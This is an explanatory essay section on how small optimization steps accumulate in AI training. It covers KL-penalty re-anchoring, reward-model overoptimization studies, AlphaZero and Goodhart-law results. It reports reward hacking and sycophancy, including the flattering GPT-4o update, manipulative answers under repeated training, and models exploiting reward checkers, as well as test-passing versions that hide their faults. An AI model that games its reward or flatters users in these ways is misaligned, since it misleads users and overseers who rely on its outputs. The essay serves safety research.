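### Limits from a fixed starting point

A fixed-start limit measures every later version against the same original. When engineers train a language model on human ratings, they often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the initial model. If *π*₀ is the initial policy, *r* the reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty is

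$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

where *y* is an answer. This has the same form as a single step of the replicator equation with a learning rate of 1/*β*, and training cannot improve on it however long it continues.

Suppose the initial model gives a manipulative answer one time in a million, and such answers earn a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With *β* = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of a manipulative answer by *e*², or about 7.4. The rate of manipulative answers settles at about seven in a million.

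That changes if engineers re-anchor the penalty, measuring each new round of training from the latest model. A company may do this without intending to loosen the limit, for example by starting each round from its last release. The odds then rise 7.4-fold in every round, and after *k* rounds the exponent is *kr*/*β*. Seven rounds raise manipulation from one answer in a million to 55 percent of answers, the same result as a single round with a penalty one seventh as strong. A quantilizer would lose its guarantee in the same way if its own recent choices became the trusted set.

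The type of fixed-start limit also matters. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 has a KL divergence of one bit from its trusted set, and it can raise a one-in-a-million action to at most two in a million. A policy that only has to stay within one bit of KL divergence could raise the same action to about 7 percent, because the divergence is an average over all actions and a large increase in one rare action adds little to it. A penalty is looser still. If a faulty answer earned a reward of 100 in the example above, its odds would rise by a factor of *e*²⁰⁰, enough to make it almost certain from any realistic starting probability.

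Fixed-start limits also restrict unusual good behaviour as much as unusual bad behaviour, so a system that stays close to what people already do is unlikely to find a cancer treatment that nobody would have tried. Engineers who want new abilities therefore have a strong reason to re-anchor.

### When small steps do not add up

The average moves 16 standard deviations in the breeding example only because every round pushes the same way. If the favoured direction were random in each round, the average would typically end up about 3.6 standard deviations from the start after 20 rounds, because random steps accumulate with the square root of their number. This happens in training when rewards conflict, as when some graders prefer short answers and others long ones. But even a slight imbalance in direction adds up. If 60 percent of the rounds favour higher scores, the average rises by 0.16 standard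 deviations per round. After 20 rounds that rise is hard to distinguish from random variation, but after 2,000 the steady part is 320 standard deviations and the random part about 35.

Variation can also run out. If the spread of candidates shrank by a tenth in every round, each gain would be a tenth smaller than the last. The average would reach 7 standard deviations after 20 rounds and could never pass 8. If a model always answers a question the same way, rewards have no variation to act on. Training on new kinds of question, or adding randomness to the answers, can supply more variation.

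Noise is a weaker barrier, because a consistent signal eventually outweighs it, as selection outweighs drift. This takes about 100 steps if the noise is ten times as large as the signal, and about a million if it is 1,000 times as large. Noise can still prevent the change if training ends before then. It can also prevent it in a longer run by destroying gains outright, as drift does when it removes the last copy of a useful gene variant.

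### The case for moderate steps

Defenders of per-step limits can answer that moderate steps give people time to notice a problem and stop. In the re-anchoring example, about 0.04 percent of answers are manipulative after three rounds, 0.3 percent after four and 55 percent after seven. If testers read 1,000 answers after each round, they have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one manipulative answer after the fourth, three rounds before such answers become the majority. If each step multiplied the odds of a manipulative answer by only 1.01, testers would have about 580 updates between the 0.3 percent level and a majority. Someone who jumped straight to the final policy would have no intermediate versions to test.

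This is a good reason to prefer small steps, but it depends on testers recognizing the behaviour and testing the model in the situations that bring it out. If engineers continue training whenever a version fails a test, then keep one that passes, they also select for versions whose faults the test misses. Small steps can still produce sudden changes in behaviour. In most of Lenski's digital populations that evolved the logic function EQU, a single mutation completed it.

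Testers also need a fixed point of comparison. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers are flattering and each update multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.01. After one update, 10.09 percent of answers are flattering. A sample of 1,000 answers cannot detect that difference, because chance alone moves the count by about ten. A team that compares each version only with the one before could therefore approve every update. After 100 updates the share is 23 percent, and a sample of the same size would clearly reveal the change if the team compared it with results from the original model.

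## Have small steps added up to strong optimization in trained AI systems?

The clearest case is board games, where hundreds of thousands of small training updates have taken programs from random moves to superhuman play. Small updates accumulate in language models too, but developers usually train those models on a proxy for the true goal. Performance on the true goal can start to fall while the proxy score is still rising.

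### From random moves to superhuman play

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. DeepMind gave the program the rules but no human games, and trained a separate neural network for each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

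The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first. Before each move, the program uses them to guide a search of 800 simulations, which usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search selected and its estimates towards the actual results, so the next search starts from a slightly better guess and finds slightly better moves.

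Each network trained for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions per step.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Overtook an earlier champion program | Stockfish, after 300,000 steps | Elmo, after 110,000 | AlphaGo Lee, after 165,000 |
| Final 100-game match | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) |
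| Rating lead implied by the match | about 100 points | about 400 | about 70 |

The last row converts each match score to Elo, the usual chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. The training times were short partly because 5,000 specialized processors generated the games and another 64 trained the networks.

An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, shows how small gains compound. It replaced its current player only when a new version beat it in 55 percent of games, or odds of 1.22 to 1. If differences in skill add up as the Elo scale assumes, 30 such replacements raise the odds to about 410 to 1, so the newest player would beat the first in 99.8 percent of games. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating one network.

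Silver and colleagues also cut the learning rate in three stages, from 0.2 to 0.0002, so the last updates were much smaller than the first. By contrast, a limit on how far AlphaZero could move from its starting point would have kept it from ever becoming good, because it began with random play and would have had to stay close to it.

Strong optimization did no harm here because the score rewarded winning under the rules, which was what the researchers wanted. The skill was also narrow. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, the same design worked for all three games, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

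### Training against a model of human preferences

Summaries and advice are harder to score than chess games. Developers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model only approximates human preferences, and its errors matter more as the language model moves away from the kinds of answer that people rated.

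The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the results.

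They then optimized language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling is single-step selection, because it generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured how far each model had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial model. The proxy score kept rising as *d* grew, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score:

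$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here *α* sets the initial gain and *β* sets how quickly it erodes. Both vary with the method and the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller *β*.

Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. In best-of-*n* sampling, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance.

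Reinforcement learning, which selects cumulatively, can overshoot by these distances with a modest amount of extra training, but best-of-*n*, which selects in a single step, would need an enormous amount of extra sampling. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence of the reinforcement-learning models grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew in proportion to the steps. A run whose gold score peaked at step 100 would have lost its whole gain by about step 270. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is only about ln *n* − 1, so if the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, the sampler would need about 50 billion answers to lose the whole gain.

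Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given distance from the initial model the gold score was the same with or without it, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

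PPO's built-in limit on each step made the policy move away from its starting point much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty. The researchers were surprised by this and could not explain it. This is some evidence that a per-step limit can do more than delay the damage, but they did not test that directly.

Replacing the proxy along the way may help as well. If developers split a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a fresh reward model for each, the formula gives

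$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Ten rounds would add 2.3*βd* to the final gold score. This assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not checked either assumption. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, cites later work by Wolf and colleagues, who found that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

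### How often the true score turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same reversal in small artificial problems, such as finding a path across a grid. They paired each true reward with a series of proxies, from close matches to unrelated ones, and optimized each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

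Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline geometrically. Every policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward defines an uphill direction. While the policy is in the interior, moving uphill on the proxy usually raises the true reward too. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and on some faces moving uphill on the proxy lowers the true reward. They used this to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline.

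The kind of error in the proxy also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modeled a proxy as the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the proxy becomes less informative about the goal as selection gets harder, but only very slowly. If very large errors are common enough, selecting harder eventually gives worse results on the goal.

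They estimate that in such cases, when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Discarding the worse half three times leaves 12.5 percent, so three mild selection steps would pass that point. Their result is a theorem about distributions, and they did not measure which kind of error real reward models make.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot know in advance where the turning point is, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on total optimization. Gao and colleagues could predict turning points only because they had a gold model that served as the ground truth. A developer who had such a model would train against it directly, so Maier and colleagues are probably right about real products. They also claim that continued optimization leads to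 loss of control, but this depends on assumptions about how capable agents will behave that none of these experiments tests.

A more recent analysis relates the safe distance to the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

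where *σ* is the spread of true quality among possible answers, *K* is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons in the feedback data, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, so a divergence beyond 6.4 nats cannot raise the limit any further. The limit on the gain is then 3.6*σ*. A thousand times more data raises it only to 5.2*σ*.

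Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies with up to 4 billion weights, and it fitted the results closely. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs, a thousandfold increase in data would justify only about 44 percent more steps. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test step-by-step training.

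### Reversals in recent language models

Newer training runs show the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded models for meeting the items on a checklist, or rubric, and tested them on questions from a different source. On medical questions the true score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions the true score fell 22 points from its peak. Better checklists can postpone the decline, as *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found in health and finance after refining its checklists with stronger and more varied example answers.

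*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a language model trained against a reward model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the language model's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 according to the reward model, but fell from 803 to 502 according to a separate reference judge. If both ratings use the standard Elo scale, the reward model would prefer the later version about 72 percent of the time, and the reference judge would prefer the earlier version about 85 percent of the time. The reference judge is also a model, so this does not prove that people would have noticed a decline.

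Engineers meet this problem often enough to have named one form of it "reference drift". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily and training looks successful while the divergence from the original model grows without limit. Scores on separate test questions fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the original model as the reference and either strengthening the penalty for diverging from it or stopping earlier.

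### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The best-known failure in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI explained on May 2, 2025 that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. One change was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Results from the standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was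 slightly off.

OpenAI combined these changes in a single update, so the episode isn't an example of successive small steps adding up. It is closer to gene variants whose effects depend on each other. It is still relevant to step-by-step limits, because a team that approves changes one at a time can miss harm that appears only when the changes are combined.

### Step size, number of steps and distance

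Most RLHF systems as of 2026 use a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The penalty's reference model is almost always the initial model, according to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025).

Training on problems with checkable answers has moved away from this penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, omits it because such models can end up far from where they began. DAPO rewards only correct final answers, which leaves less room for gaming than a reward model does. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also left the penalty out.

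*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) comes closest to comparing smaller steps with a fixed starting point. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize text. Some runs penalized moving away from the initial model, and others rewarded varied output instead.

Without the penalty, all three models quickly over-optimized at a learning rate of one in a million. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest trained stably, but the middle one still over-optimized, even at a twentieth of the original rate. With the penalty, the middle model remained stable at the full rate.

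Each setting had only one run, so the odd result for the middle model could be chance. The stable runs may also have just been slow, since at a tenth of the learning rate, a model needs roughly ten times as many steps to go as far in a consistent direction.

How far a model moves from its starting point does not by itself determine the effect of training either. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 300,000 science questions and answers that showed no reasoning. The model learned to imitate the answers, without a reward. It diverged steadily from the original, and its reasoning got worse. When they trained only certain layers of the network, several settings improved the target task and preserved reasoning. They argue that, for a given amount of drift, the direction of the change determines the outcome.

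The quality of the proxy also matters. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model adjusted to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A policy trained on it without a KL penalty ended up far from its starting point and still performed well.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) systematically varied the training step across 910 runs in 13 settings. The changes included raising and lowering the learning rate up to fourfold, removing a cap on the size of the gradient and adding a strong KL penalty. In every setting, the best predictor of learning was the number of groups of attempts that had succeeded. But this result concerns how much a model learned, and the fitted curve failed for learning rates lower than those it was fitted to. The study leaves open whether small steps reduce the final distance or the harm.

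None of these experiments varies step size and number of steps independently while measuring both the final distance and the true score, so the evidence does not show whether step size or number of steps predicts the damage. An experiment to test this would train copies of one model against one proxy, score them with a separate gold judge, and try every combination of several per-step limits and several run lengths. It would run each combination several times, both with and without a penalty for distance from the initial model.

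Two of its settings might be 20 steps of 0.01 nats each and 200 steps of 0.0001 nats each. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, steps in the second setting are a tenth as long. If all the steps point the same way, both runs end about 4 nats from the start. If the directions are random, they end about 0.2 and 0.02 nats away. Comparing runs that end the same number of nats from the start would show whether shorter steps themselves protect the true score, as Gao and colleagues' observation about PPO suggests they might.

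### Why training levels off or collapses

Steps can be too small to accumulate within a normal run. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful run on school mathematics problems. In four runs with a very low learning rate, it was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps, regardless of the starting model or the task. With steady drift, the longest of these runs should have moved much further than the shortest, so most of the movement was probably noise.

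Limits can also be too tight. *ARMOR* (2026) studied models that had begun to over-optimize, and penalized their divergence from the best version so far. A very strong penalty kept training stable only by holding the model so close to that version that it stopped improving.

The penalty is also large when the model gives answers that the reference would rarely give, but small when it stops giving good ones. A model that dropped half of its reference's answers, by probability, and kept the rest in proportion would incur a penalty of only 0.69 nats. Training can therefore narrow a model's range of answers considerably within a modest limit, which leaves later steps with less variation to select from.

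Other runs collapse into strange behaviour. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) closely examines a run whose accuracy on new questions peaked at step 110. By step 250, the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from 1.8 at the start, and 91 percent of responses never finished their reasoning section. The researchers found little sign that the model was tricking the answer checker. They blamed the heavy weight this run gave to a graded reward, since a run with a lighter weight showed no such change, though that run lasted only 141 steps.

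Image generators can collapse as well. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a model for producing legible text in its pictures and measured each change against a reference copy that followed the model as it trained. When the copy followed quickly, the model learned faster, but its pictures degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the text-reading program that gave the reward. A stronger penalty for departing from the initial model usually gave better pictures but slower learning.
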